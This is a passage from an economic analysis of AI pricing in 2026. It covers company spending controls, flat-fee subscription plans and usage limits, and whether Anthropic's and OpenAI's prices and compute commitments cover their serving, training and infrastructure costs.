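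In the most extreme case, Axios reported in June that an unnamed company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Axios's source was a consultant to the company's chief financial officer. The sum would have been about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue that spring, which was $3.9 billion. At the rates for Opus 4.8, it would have bought about 172 million of the 19-step agent tasks from the first section, or some 17,000 per engineer at a company with 10,000 engineers. Agents running unattended could do that many, but a second-hand account isn't enough evidence for a sum this large.

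Uber's president, Macdonald, said on a podcast that it was hard to connect higher spending on Claude with more useful features for customers, according to Ramp. If spending had continued at the pace of the first four months, Uber would have needed three times its original full-year budget.

Under an annual budget alone, a few people can use most of the money early. A monthly cap on each employee prevents this, and it can save a lot when spending is uneven. Suppose 95 employees spend $75 a month each and five spend $1,500 each. A cap of $500 would not affect the 95 and would lower the total bill by 34%. But the five may be doing the company's most valuable work with AI, and the cap could stop their agents halfway through it.

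Approval rules work better for projects than for single tasks, because approving a task can cost more than running it. Three minutes of a $60-an-hour manager's time costs $3, while the 19-step task costs $1.96 on Opus 5.5. Some businesses have made a cheaper model the default, a policy that costs almost nothing to administer and needs no approvals.

How tight such controls should be depends on what the spending achieves, and there is little evidence on that. The Bain survey, in which 40% of companies reported savings of less than 10%, combines light and heavy users and leaves out gains in revenue. Sacra cites a much better result from the accounting firm PwC, which reported cutting an insurance-underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. But PwC also sells services based on Claude, and a faster process doesn't necessarily cost less.

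The tiers at least show how much AI would have to achieve to pay for itself. A company in the top tier spends $10,200 a month per employee, or $122,400 a year. If an employee costs $200,000 a year and produces work worth that much, AI has to raise the value of that work by 61% to cover its cost. The median firm spends $196 a year per employee, so AI has to save the same employee about two hours a year.

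## Individual subscribers, flat fees and usage limits

Individuals who pay for AI mostly pay a flat monthly fee, which covers their use up to a limit. Agents use many more tokens than chat, so a subscriber who runs agents can cost the seller much more than one on the same plan who only chats. Whether the plan makes money depends on who signs up and how much the seller lets them use.

### Who a flat fee attracts

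A $200 monthly plan saves a person money only if the tokens they use would have cost more than $200 at the per-token price. With the 19-step agent task from the first section, which cost $5.80 on Astra at launch, the plan starts saving money at the 35th task of the month. People who expect to run at least that many tasks therefore have more reason to subscribe than people who expect to run fewer. Economists call this adverse selection. Health insurers face the same problem when the people most eager to buy generous cover are those who expect to be ill.

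A flat fee also changes which tasks people run after they subscribe. Another task costs them nothing extra, so they may run one that is worth only $1 to them, which they would not do if they had to pay $5.80 for it.

Two users' accounts illustrate the selection, though they don't show how common it is. In *I don't really get ULTRA Plan*, a 2025 thread on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, one programmer valued their use at $2,000 to $3,000 a month and welcomed a new $200 plan as a way to save. The AI Downside quotes a Hacker News user who put $10 toward having Astra help prepare for a fantasy sports auction. Astra used $3.50 and then stopped because the next step would have exceeded the spending limit, and the user bought a $100 subscription.

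Light users subscribe too, some because they don't know in advance how much they will use, and others to avoid a surprise bill or the trouble of setting up API access. They pay more than they cost, and the difference helps pay for the heavy users. But if the seller raises the fee to cover heavy use, the light users leave first. Suppose a plan has ten subscribers who cost the seller $10, $20 and so on up to $100 a month, and each would pay up to 20% more than they cost. A fee of $55 would cover the average cost if everyone stayed, but the four lightest users would leave. The remaining six cost $75 on average, and if the seller raises the fee to $75, two more leave. The fee settles at $90, with three subscribers left. Sellers can avoid this by limiting use and offering a choice of plans.

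### A $580 month on a $200 plan

A subscriber who pays $200 a month and runs 100 of the $5.80 tasks uses $580 of service at list price. Suppose the seller's other subscribers each pay $20 a month and run one such task. If the service cost the seller its full list price, each of them would pay $14.20 more than they cost to serve, and it would take 27 of them to cover the $380 shortfall.

The real shortfall is smaller, because list prices include a profit. In Morningstar's interview, Rolfes estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, at about 44%. Zhang and colleagues' study of OpenRouter used a margin of 73%. Neither figure applies to one subscriber's use of one model, but together they show how much the answer can change:

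| Cost of service, as a share of list price | Cost of the heavy subscriber | Gain or loss on the $200 fee | Light subscribers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $580 | −$380 | 27 |
| 56% | $325 | −$125 | 8 |
| 27% | $157 | +$43 | None |

The seller breaks even on the heavy subscriber alone if serving that subscriber costs about 34% of the list price of their usage. Claims that a $200 subscriber costs an AI company thousands of dollars usually value usage at list price, so they overstate the loss.

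The $380 isn't lost revenue either, since someone paying $5.80 per task might run 20 tasks instead of 100. The true cost also depends on the time of day. At night, when chips would otherwise be idle, an extra task costs little more than the electricity. At a busy time it may displace a customer who would have paid list price, in which case the seller gives up about $5.80. This gives sellers a reason to set a limit for every few hours, which spreads use over the day, as well as a weekly limit, which caps the total.

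The choice of model matters at least as much. With the same token counts, 100 tasks cost $392 at list price on GPT-6.2 Astra and $98 on GPT-6.2 Sol. A seller that loses money on a heavy subscriber could make a profit by sending most of that person's work to the smaller model.

### From generous plans to metered ones

OpenAI launched its $200 Pro plan in December 2024. A month later, Altman wrote on X that the company was losing money on it because people used it much more than expected. Cursor and Anthropic ran into the same problem in 2025, when coding agents became popular.

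Cursor's older plan allowed 500 requests. Counting requests controls costs badly, because one request may be a short question and another may start an agent that works for an hour. In 2025 Cursor switched to limits on use within a period of time. In the forum thread *I don't really get ULTRA Plan*, a reply on the company's behalf said that most users would not notice, but that people who ran several tabs or background agents would hit the limits quickly. Cursor aimed its $200 Ultra plan at these heavier users. A reply in another thread, *Clarification on ultra limit*, said the $200 bought $400 of AI usage plus a bonus, 20 times the allowance on the Pro plan, which implies that Pro came with about $20 of usage. Cursor still charged a flat fee but now measured the allowance in dollars.

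In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers on top of its existing ones, and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some people were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth on a $200 plan. Even $20,000 would be 100 times the fee. At list price, it would take about 1,400 of the light subscribers in the example above to pay for that person's usage.

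In April 2026 OpenAI added a $100 plan between its $20 and $200 plans. Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users* reports that the new plan allowed five times as much use as the $20 Plus plan, while the $200 plan allowed 20 times as much. The $200 plan therefore cost half as much per unit of allowed use as the other two. This volume discount made the most expensive plan especially attractive to the people who cost the most to serve.

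Claude Fable 5 put more strain on flat fees. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that Anthropic at first let subscribers use Fable within their allowances as a promotion. From July 20, 2026, subscribers to the Max plan, which started at $100, could spend only half of their weekly limit on Fable. The limit itself fell by a third the same day because a temporary bonus ended. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got a one-time credit of $100, enough for 17 of the example tasks, and then had to pay API prices for Fable.

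### The wait for Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, but most paying ChatGPT subscribers could not use it that day. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) reports that a small group of business and security partners got it first. Altman apologized the next day for a "messy" rollout. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that OpenAI said the same day that the rollout had reached Plus subscribers, though only in Codex and in Work, ChatGPT's agent for longer jobs. Using Astra in an ordinary chat required a Pro plan, which allowed 50 messages a week for $100 or 200 messages a week for $200.

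OpenAI compensated subscribers for a capacity shortage with usage resets, which restore a used-up allowance and in effect promise more capacity in the future. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* lists one reset for September 3 and another for September 4, which eligible subscribers could save for later.

Cybersecurity risk could explain the delay even if OpenAI had enough chips. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for that risk under its own safety framework, which was a reason to release it gradually. But a spokesperson also mentioned computing capacity, describing Astra as a very large model.

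OpenAI's decision the following week is better evidence. On September 10, after what the company called unprecedented demand for Astra, it stopped selling new $200 subscriptions (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). It would have had little reason to turn away customers willing to pay $200 a month if it had chips to spare. It kept selling the $100 plan. If the April allowances still applied, the $200 plan offered four times as much use for twice the price, so OpenAI would want to stop selling that plan first if it was short of chips.

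Sales resumed on September 30 at the same price, but with about half the previous allowance, measured in dollars at API prices. Existing subscribers would keep the old allowance for another month. In September, OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributed the reduction to "our increasingly efficient models". That was fair to people who used GPT-6 Sol, because it cost half as much per token as its predecessor did at its promotional price, so half the allowance bought the same number of tokens. Astra's price had not changed, so anyone who subscribed for Astra would get only about half as many tokens for the same subscription price.

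Subscribers could also pay more. Constantin (2026), in *'A new renaissance of creativity'*, reports that OpenAI launched a $500 plan at its developer conference on September 29, and that the main attraction was OpenAI's fastest speed. Speed suits a top plan because people with urgent work will pay for it and most others can do without it.

On October 30, the day existing subscribers were due to lose half their allowance, OpenAI reversed its decision. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, describes the change as a doubling of limits on all three Pro plans. For many people on the $200 plan, though, it only canceled the cut. Subscribers who still had the old allowance kept it, and those on the reduced allowance had theirs doubled to the old level. The $100 and $500 plans did get twice as much as before. OpenAI could hardly have done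 that if capacity had been as tight as in September, so the worst of the shortage had probably passed within two months.

### What a subscription buys now

In early December 2026, the main individual plans offer this much access to each company's most capable model:

| Plan | Monthly price | Access to the top model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex, about 5 to 45 messages per five hours |
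| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Astra in Work, Codex and ordinary chat, with no five-hour limit in Work and Codex |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Fable at an extra charge for all use |
| Claude Max | $100 | Fable for up to half of the weekly limit |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | Fable for up to half of a weekly limit twice as high as Max's |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | None |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Gemini 4 Carbon in Google Search only |
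| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Gemini 4 Carbon in Search and the Gemini app |

The $20 plans give limited or no access to the best models, and fuller access starts at about $100. List prices help explain why. If a Plus subscriber sent five Astra messages in one five-hour window, and each started a job as large as the example task, that usage would cost $29 at launch list prices, more than the monthly fee. A weekly limit may stop the subscriber from doing this often.

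OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send roughly three times as many messages to GPT-6 Sol as to Astra. The gap in API prices is larger, with Astra costing five times as much per token. The more likely reason for the difference is that Astra uses fewer tokens per message, but OpenAI may instead be giving subscribers a better deal on it. Failed work also counts against the weekly allowance.

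Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that Fable uses up the weekly limit faster than other Claude models. If Fable uses it up twice as fast as Opus, in line with their prices, a Max subscriber can do at most a quarter as much work with Fable as with Opus alone. Temporary launch offers for Fable 5.2 add some extra use. Martinez's *Claude Max Plan* gives the price of Claude Pro, and Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* gives the price of Max.

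Until October, Anthropic sold Ultra under the name "Max 20x". EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that the price and weekly allowance stayed the same when the name changed. Anthropic now lists Ultra's weekly limit as ten times that of Claude Pro, so the "20x" apparently referred to the five-hour limit. Ultra also costs ten times as much as Pro, so it offers no volume discount on weekly use. By contrast, Google's $199.99 plan allows 20 times as much use as its $19.99 plan.

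Anthropic gives Max subscribers $100 a month in API credits and Ultra subscribers $200, matching their monthly fees. A programmer who would have spent that much on the API anyway in effect gets the subscription free. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they may bring in developers who later spend more.

Prices are falling for the cheapest plans. The Decoder's *Google overhauls its AI subscriptions at I/O 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Plus plan cost $7.99 earlier in the year, and Google's *Get more out of Gemini* now lists it at $4.99. Google can also bundle AI with things people already buy from it. Its Pro plan includes 5 terabytes of storage and a basic version of YouTube Premium, so subscribers may keep it for reasons unrelated to Gemini.

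Rolfes expects charges for use to replace Anthropic's subscriptions, and charges for completed tasks to replace those later. So far, all three companies have combined subscriptions with charges for use by selling extra usage to subscribers who reach their limits. OpenAI also sells some of these subscribers an instant reset, which brings forward the next week's allowance. In late November, OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* still listed three flat monthly prices for Pro, the highest of them introduced only two months earlier. Flat fees with paid extras will probably last longer than Rolfes expects, because they give light users a predictable bill and make heavy users pay for more of what they use.

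### How many people pay, and for how long

Few consumers pay for AI. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports on card data covering 174 million consumers. If the 2.9% applies directly to that group, about 5 million of them pay. Card records can miss plans that employers buy, and possibly subscriptions paid for through Apple's or Google's app stores, so the true share of Americans with a paid plan may be somewhat higher.

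OpenAI's worldwide numbers look more impressive. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's announcement in early December that over 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, compared with over 50 million in February. But February's figure counted only consumers, and the new one adds business plans, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* (Kowalski, 2026). OpenAI has not said how the 100 million divides between consumer and business plans.

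The apparent doubling in subscriptions may therefore not mean that consumers are more willing to pay. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February and has about 1.2 billion now. If consumers subscribed at the same rate as in February, about 5.6%, there would be 67 million consumer subscriptions today, and business plans could account for the other 33 million. Most people also use ChatGPT lightly. In September, OpenAI counted over 35 million weekly users of Work and Codex, the products in which people run agents. They were about 3% of all users, and flat fees will be harder to sustain if that share rises.

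Providers also struggle to keep subscribers. In the Harvard data, the largest providers kept fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. If people canceled at a steady rate, at least 5.6% would leave every month, and the average subscriber would stay for less than 18 months. A $20-a-month subscription would then bring in less than $360 in total. A provider with 50 million subscribers would need to win more than 25 million new or returning ones each year to stay the same size.

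Someone who leaves ChatGPT for a paid Claude plan counts as a loss for OpenAI but is still paying for AI. Lisa writes that people see chatbots as interchangeable, and that price and integration with other products may decide which companies keep their subscribers. That is closer to the commodity view than anything in the business data, where customers paid much more for Claude even when they could switch easily.

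Spending by individuals also grows less easily than spending by businesses that pay by the token. A consumer who uses a $20 plan ten times as much still pays $20, unless they reach a limit and buy credits or a bigger plan. Usage limits are therefore the main way heavier use by individual subscribers raises revenue.

Advertising brings in money from people who won't subscribe. OpenAI shows ads on its free plan and on ChatGPT Go, according to Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026). OpenAI priced Go at $8 a month in *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. So many people use ChatGPT for free that ads would not have to earn much from each of them. If OpenAI made $1 a month from each of 1.1 billion people, it would collect $13.2 billion a year, as much as from 55 million Plus subscriptions. A dollar could cover a good deal of chat on a small model, but at list price one example task on GPT-6.2 Astra would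 cost almost four months of one person's ad revenue.

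## Whether prices cover the cost of serving and training models

Claims that an AI lab is profitable or losing money often mix up three questions. A lab can sell every token for more than it costs to serve and still lose money on its models, because training them costs too much. It can also earn back each model and still run out of cash, because it ordered more computing power than it can pay for. The best public figures are in Anthropic's prospectus, though they answer some of the questions better than others:

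| Question | Condition | Public figures for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does a token sell for more than it costs to serve? | Price per token > serving cost per token | Total revenue and total cost of serving customers |
| Does a model earn back its development cost before it is replaced? | (Monthly revenue − monthly serving cost) × months on sale ≥ development cost | Total research spending |
| Can the company pay for the computing power it has ordered? | Cash in hand + revenue + new money raised − other costs ≥ payments due, in every year | Cash, revenue and a rough schedule of payments |

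Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that the filing omits how many tokens Anthropic processed and what each one cost. American oil companies have to report their output, average price and average cost per barrel, but no such rule covers tokens. Outsiders therefore have to work from company totals.

### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus on November 2. The quarterly figures below, in billions of dollars, combine totals from Rijo, Sacra and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Compute means the chips and data centers used to train and run the models.

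| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 |
| Other operating costs | 3.01 | 5.03 | 7.66 |
| **Operating result** | **−1.67** | **+0.97** | **−0.57** |

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, and its costs rose by $6.9 billion. It spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter but still far below the $2.51 it spent in early 2025, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*.

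Anthropic blames the loss mainly on two items. One is $5.0 billion of compute that it bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. The other is $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares, which cost no cash. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted result, which leaves out the donation charges and the cost of paying employees in shares:

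| Third quarter of 2026 | Result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Operating result | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| Without donation matching ($2.0 billion) | +$1.4 billion | 8% |
| Also without share-based pay (about $1.1 billion) | +$2.5 billion | 15% |

The share-based pay figure is what remains of the gap after subtracting donation matching. The adjusted margin was four points higher in the second quarter, at 19%. The 8% margin is probably a fairer measure of the business, because employees would presumably want more cash if they got no shares. It matches the second quarter's unadjusted margin, although that quarter may also have included some donation charges.

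The adjusted figures still rightly include the short-term compute, because Anthropic used those chips. Only the premium it paid for them is unusual, and its size isn't public. If short-term compute cost twice as much as long-term compute, a multi-year contract for the same chips would have saved $2.5 billion, and the adjusted margin would have been about 30%. With a 50% premium, the adjusted margin would have been about 25%.

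SpaceX may be one of the short-term suppliers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. A full quarter at that rate comes to $3.75 billion, which would be three-quarters of the $5.0 billion if Anthropic counts the deal as short-term.

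Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion. As Nolan explains, most of it came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. That rise has no bearing on whether Anthropic's prices cover its costs.

### The cost of serving tokens

The accounting line closest to serving cost is cost of revenue, which is what a company spends directly on providing what it sells. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put Anthropic's at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so the gross margin was 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Cost of revenue had risen 135% in a year while revenue rose 14-fold, which implies a gross margin of about 12% in the first half of 2025.

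Outside estimates had been lower, including the two in the subscription example, which were 73% and PitchBook's 44% for the second quarter of 2026. According to Galileo Research (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's margin on serving rose from 38% to over 70% while its annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion.

The 85% margin depends on how Anthropic divides its compute between serving customers and research, since the same chips can do both. It has to decide, for example, where to count idle chips and free use of Claude. Strauss and O'Reilly also note that more than 40% of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each of them. If some of those payments fall outside the cost of revenue, the true margin on a token is lower.

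One way around the problem is to count all of Anthropic's compute, including training, as a cost of serving customers. Even then, 52% of revenue is left after compute in the second quarter and 42% in the third. For PitchBook's 44% margin to be right, serving customers in the second quarter would have to cost about $0.9 billion more than the company's entire compute bill. So on average, Anthropic sells tokens for well above what they cost to serve, however it divides compute costs between training and serving.

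If serving costs 15% of the list price, even the heavy subscriber in the previous section, who used $580 of service on a $200 plan, would be comfortably profitable, costing the seller about $85. However, the 15% figure is an average over all of Anthropic's products and may not hold for a top-tier model at a busy time of day.

A rough estimate of hardware costs also suggests wide margins on the most capable models. The SGLang Team's machines, described in the first section, each generated about 80 million output tokens an hour while serving a DeepSeek model. If each of a machine's eight chips costs $2 an hour, output tokens cost 20 cents per million and input tokens about 9 cents. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. It doesn't publish the model's size, but even if Astra cost 50 times as much to serve as DeepSeek's model, a million output tokens would cost about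 $10 to generate.

Margins are much thinner on the cheapest models. DeepSeek-V3.2's output sold for 42 cents per million tokens, so a company that rented chips to serve it would lose money on output if its machines were busy less than about half of the time. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest token prices are below the cost of serving and that private lenders fund the difference. If so, some of the cheap alternatives to frontier models could become more expensive when the lending stops, which people who hold the commodity view tend to overlook.

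### The cost of the next model

Herrera and Kahn report that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. But the company's total compute bill for those six months was $8.9 billion, so the $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay and other costs. Subtracting the cost of revenue from the compute bill leaves at least $6.5 billion not spent on serving paying customers. By that measure, Anthropic uses far more computing power for research than for serving its customers.

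Anthropic had $13.9 billion left from its first-half sales after the cost of revenue. That covered the $9.7 billion it spent on research and left $4.2 billion. Sales, administration and other costs were about $4.9 billion, so it had an operating loss of $0.7 billion for the half-year.

These figures compare the income from existing models with spending on future ones, so they don't show whether any model earned back its own cost. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop in one year and earns $10 billion after serving costs in the next, while the lab spends $12 billion on its successor. The lab reports a $2 billion loss in the second year, although the first model earned two and a half times what it cost. If the successor also earns $10 billion, the lab will lose $2 billion on it, but that won't be clear until the third year.

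A fairer comparison is between this year's income and last year's training spending. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous document, puts Anthropic's 2025 training spending at $4.1 billion across all its models. The $13.9 billion in income from the first half of 2026 is more than three times that. Even if the true training figure is twice as high, the models trained in 2025 seem, as a group, to have paid for their training within months.

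The result could be very different for the top tier alone. In the rough illustration given earlier, Fable 5 brought in about $7 billion a year. At an 85% margin, that would leave about $0.5 billion a month after serving costs. After returning to the market, Fable 5 had about two months before Fable 5.1 replaced it, so it would have earned only about $1 billion in that time.

Whether this was enough depends on what Fable 5 cost to train and how much of that work carried over to Fable 5.1 and 5.2. If the later versions build on the same training, Anthropic has more time to earn back the cost. Work on the largest model may also improve the cheaper ones, in which case Opus customers pay for some of Fable's development. A lab can afford a disappointing top model if the models below it sell well, whereas the ladder view assumes that every top model must earn enough during its lead.

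### $895 billion of computing power

By November 2, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its third-quarter revenue at an annual rate, which was $67.8 billion. But the payments run until 2045, and Sacra's account of the filing gives enough detail for a rough schedule:

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
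|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's scheduled payments will be hardest to meet from 2028 to 2030. The schedule is easier to meet than equal payments over six years, which would be about $149 billion a year. After 2030, the average annual payment is lower than Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, although the company will surely sign more contracts before then.

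The growth that Anthropic needs depends on its costs other than compute. Excluding donation matching and share-based pay, these were 27% of third-quarter revenue. The growth rate below applies if that share stays the same, leaving 73% of revenue for compute, and Anthropic buys no compute beyond what it has ordered. It is the rate by which revenue in the 12 months to September 2027 would exceed the $67.8 billion, and by which revenue would grow in each later year.

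Anthropic could also spend its reserves. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) then offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, nearly all of them new shares whose proceeds would go to the company. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That brings the reserves to roughly $210 billion.

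| Revenue growth per year | Left for compute by end of 2030 | Surplus or gap against the $447.5 billion due | After spending all reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $210 billion | −$237 billion | −$27 billion |
| 5% | $240 billion | −$208 billion | +$2 billion |
| 30% | $444 billion | −$3 billion | +$207 billion |
| 50% | $697 billion | +$250 billion | +$460 billion |

Revenue therefore has to grow by about 30% a year to cover the payments without drawing on Anthropic's reserves, or by about 5% a year if the company spends all of them. At 40% growth, compute would take 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, as it did in the third quarter. Even Anthropic's slower growth in August and September, at 3% to 5% a month, equals 43% to 80% a year. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue had already reached $80 billion by the end of October.

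By these calculations, the commitments look less reckless than their total suggests, provided revenue doesn't fall. If revenue dropped by half and stayed there while other costs didn't change, Anthropic would be about $170 billion short by the end of 2030, even after spending its reserves. Such a drop could happen quickly because many customers can leave with little or no notice. The $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come would cover only a fifth of the next 12 months' compute payments.

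Anthropic is trying to narrow this mismatch by offering businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. So far, though, sales without long commitments have grown faster than sales with them. In the third quarter, contracted revenue grew by 28%, from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion, while actual revenue grew by 47%.

Anthropic could also cut some of its own costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven contracts in the first version of the prospectus, worth $630 billion in total. Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion of that, or about 70%. Canceling the rest would reduce its costs, but it would also lose the capacity to serve more customers.

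Operating profit will become a weaker guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills. Until recently, the company mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that it is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and that it accounts for these leases more like investments. Cash flow will be a better measure, and so far it has been good, with operations bringing in $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

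Revenue growth of 30% a year would cover Anthropic's compute bill but would probably disappoint shareholders, who are counting on much more. PitchBook estimated that the company's valuation of $965 billion in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, or growth of roughly 50% to 60% a year. In November Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range in its filing. They opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed the first day just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), for a valuation of about $1.75 trillion.

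### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI's finances are harder to examine because it has not published a prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Nearly half of that spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

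Those accounts show an operating loss of $20.9 billion, or 160% of revenue, but they predate GPT-5.6, Astra and the price cuts of 2026. A lab's results can change quickly. According to Parekh, Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025, about 180% of its revenue. A year later it made its first quarterly operating profit. A large operating loss also doesn't mean that OpenAI sells tokens below cost. OpenAI serves far more free users than Anthropic does, and it may be spending more on future models.

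Galileo Research cites leaked financial documents, first reported by The Wall Street Journal, in which OpenAI projected $121 billion of training costs in 2028. Anthropic expected its own training costs to peak at about $30 billion. If OpenAI kept 70% of its revenue after serving costs, it would need to take in $173 billion in 2028 to cover training alone, about 13 times its 2025 revenue. With the same margin, Anthropic would need $43 billion, less than its current revenue. But Anthropic's projection may be out of date, because its compute contracts for 2028 to 2030 are several times as large.

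### Scarce chips or empty ones

Events in the third quarter can support two opposite predictions about prices. One is that a shortage of chips will keep token prices up. Anthropic paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term compute, which suggests it did not have enough under contract, and OpenAI turned away new $200 subscribers in September. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing power than it has ordered. When every chip is busy, a lab has no reason to sell tokens cheaply, because another customer will pay full price.

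But scarcity benefits whoever owns the chips, and Anthropic rents most of the chips it uses. In the third quarter, some of what its customers paid for scarce capacity went to its suppliers, and its adjusted margin fell even though usage grew quickly. Prices can therefore stay high without leaving the labs much profit. As cheaper long-term capacity replaces short-term compute, margins could recover even if token prices fall.

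The other reading is that the same long-term capacity will force prices down. Anthropic usually orders computing power 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that has to pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. An airline with empty seats gains from selling a ticket at almost any price, because an extra passenger costs very little.

Suppose a lab pays $60 million a month for capacity that could serve 100 trillion tokens, plus 10 cents per million tokens for electricity. At $1 per million tokens, it sells 50 trillion tokens. It then considers a 25% price cut. As in the earlier example, the elasticity is 2 if rivals keep their prices and 0.5 if they make the same cut:

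| Price per million tokens | Tokens sold | Revenue | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50 trillion | $50 million | $65 million | −$15 million |
| $0.75, rivals keep their prices | 89 trillion | $67 million | $69 million | −$2 million |
| $0.75, rivals also cut | 58 trillion | $43 million | $66 million | −$22 million |

If every lab cuts prices to fill its idle chips, they all lose more money, but high gross margins make cutting prices more tempting. Parekh describes Anthropic's margin as OpenAI's opportunity, because OpenAI now knows how far it could undercut Anthropic before Anthropic would have to sell below cost to match it.

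Unlike an airline, a lab can use its idle capacity for research. Anthropic already uses most of its computing power for work other than serving paying customers, so it could absorb a fall in demand for a while without cutting prices. The research might produce a better model, but it would not bring in revenue to cover that year's costs.

For 2026, the evidence for a compute shortage is stronger. Price cuts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by only about $600 million, and the company was still short of compute. The November cuts to top-tier prices fit this explanation less well, unless the new models are also much cheaper to run.

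Anthropic is more likely to have idle chips from mid-2027. Capacity that it ordered in the spring of 2026, when its revenue was more than doubling each quarter, should arrive in the second half of 2027. The prospectus doesn't show how much of the contracted capacity Anthropic has received or is using, so a price cut may be the first sign that it has too much.
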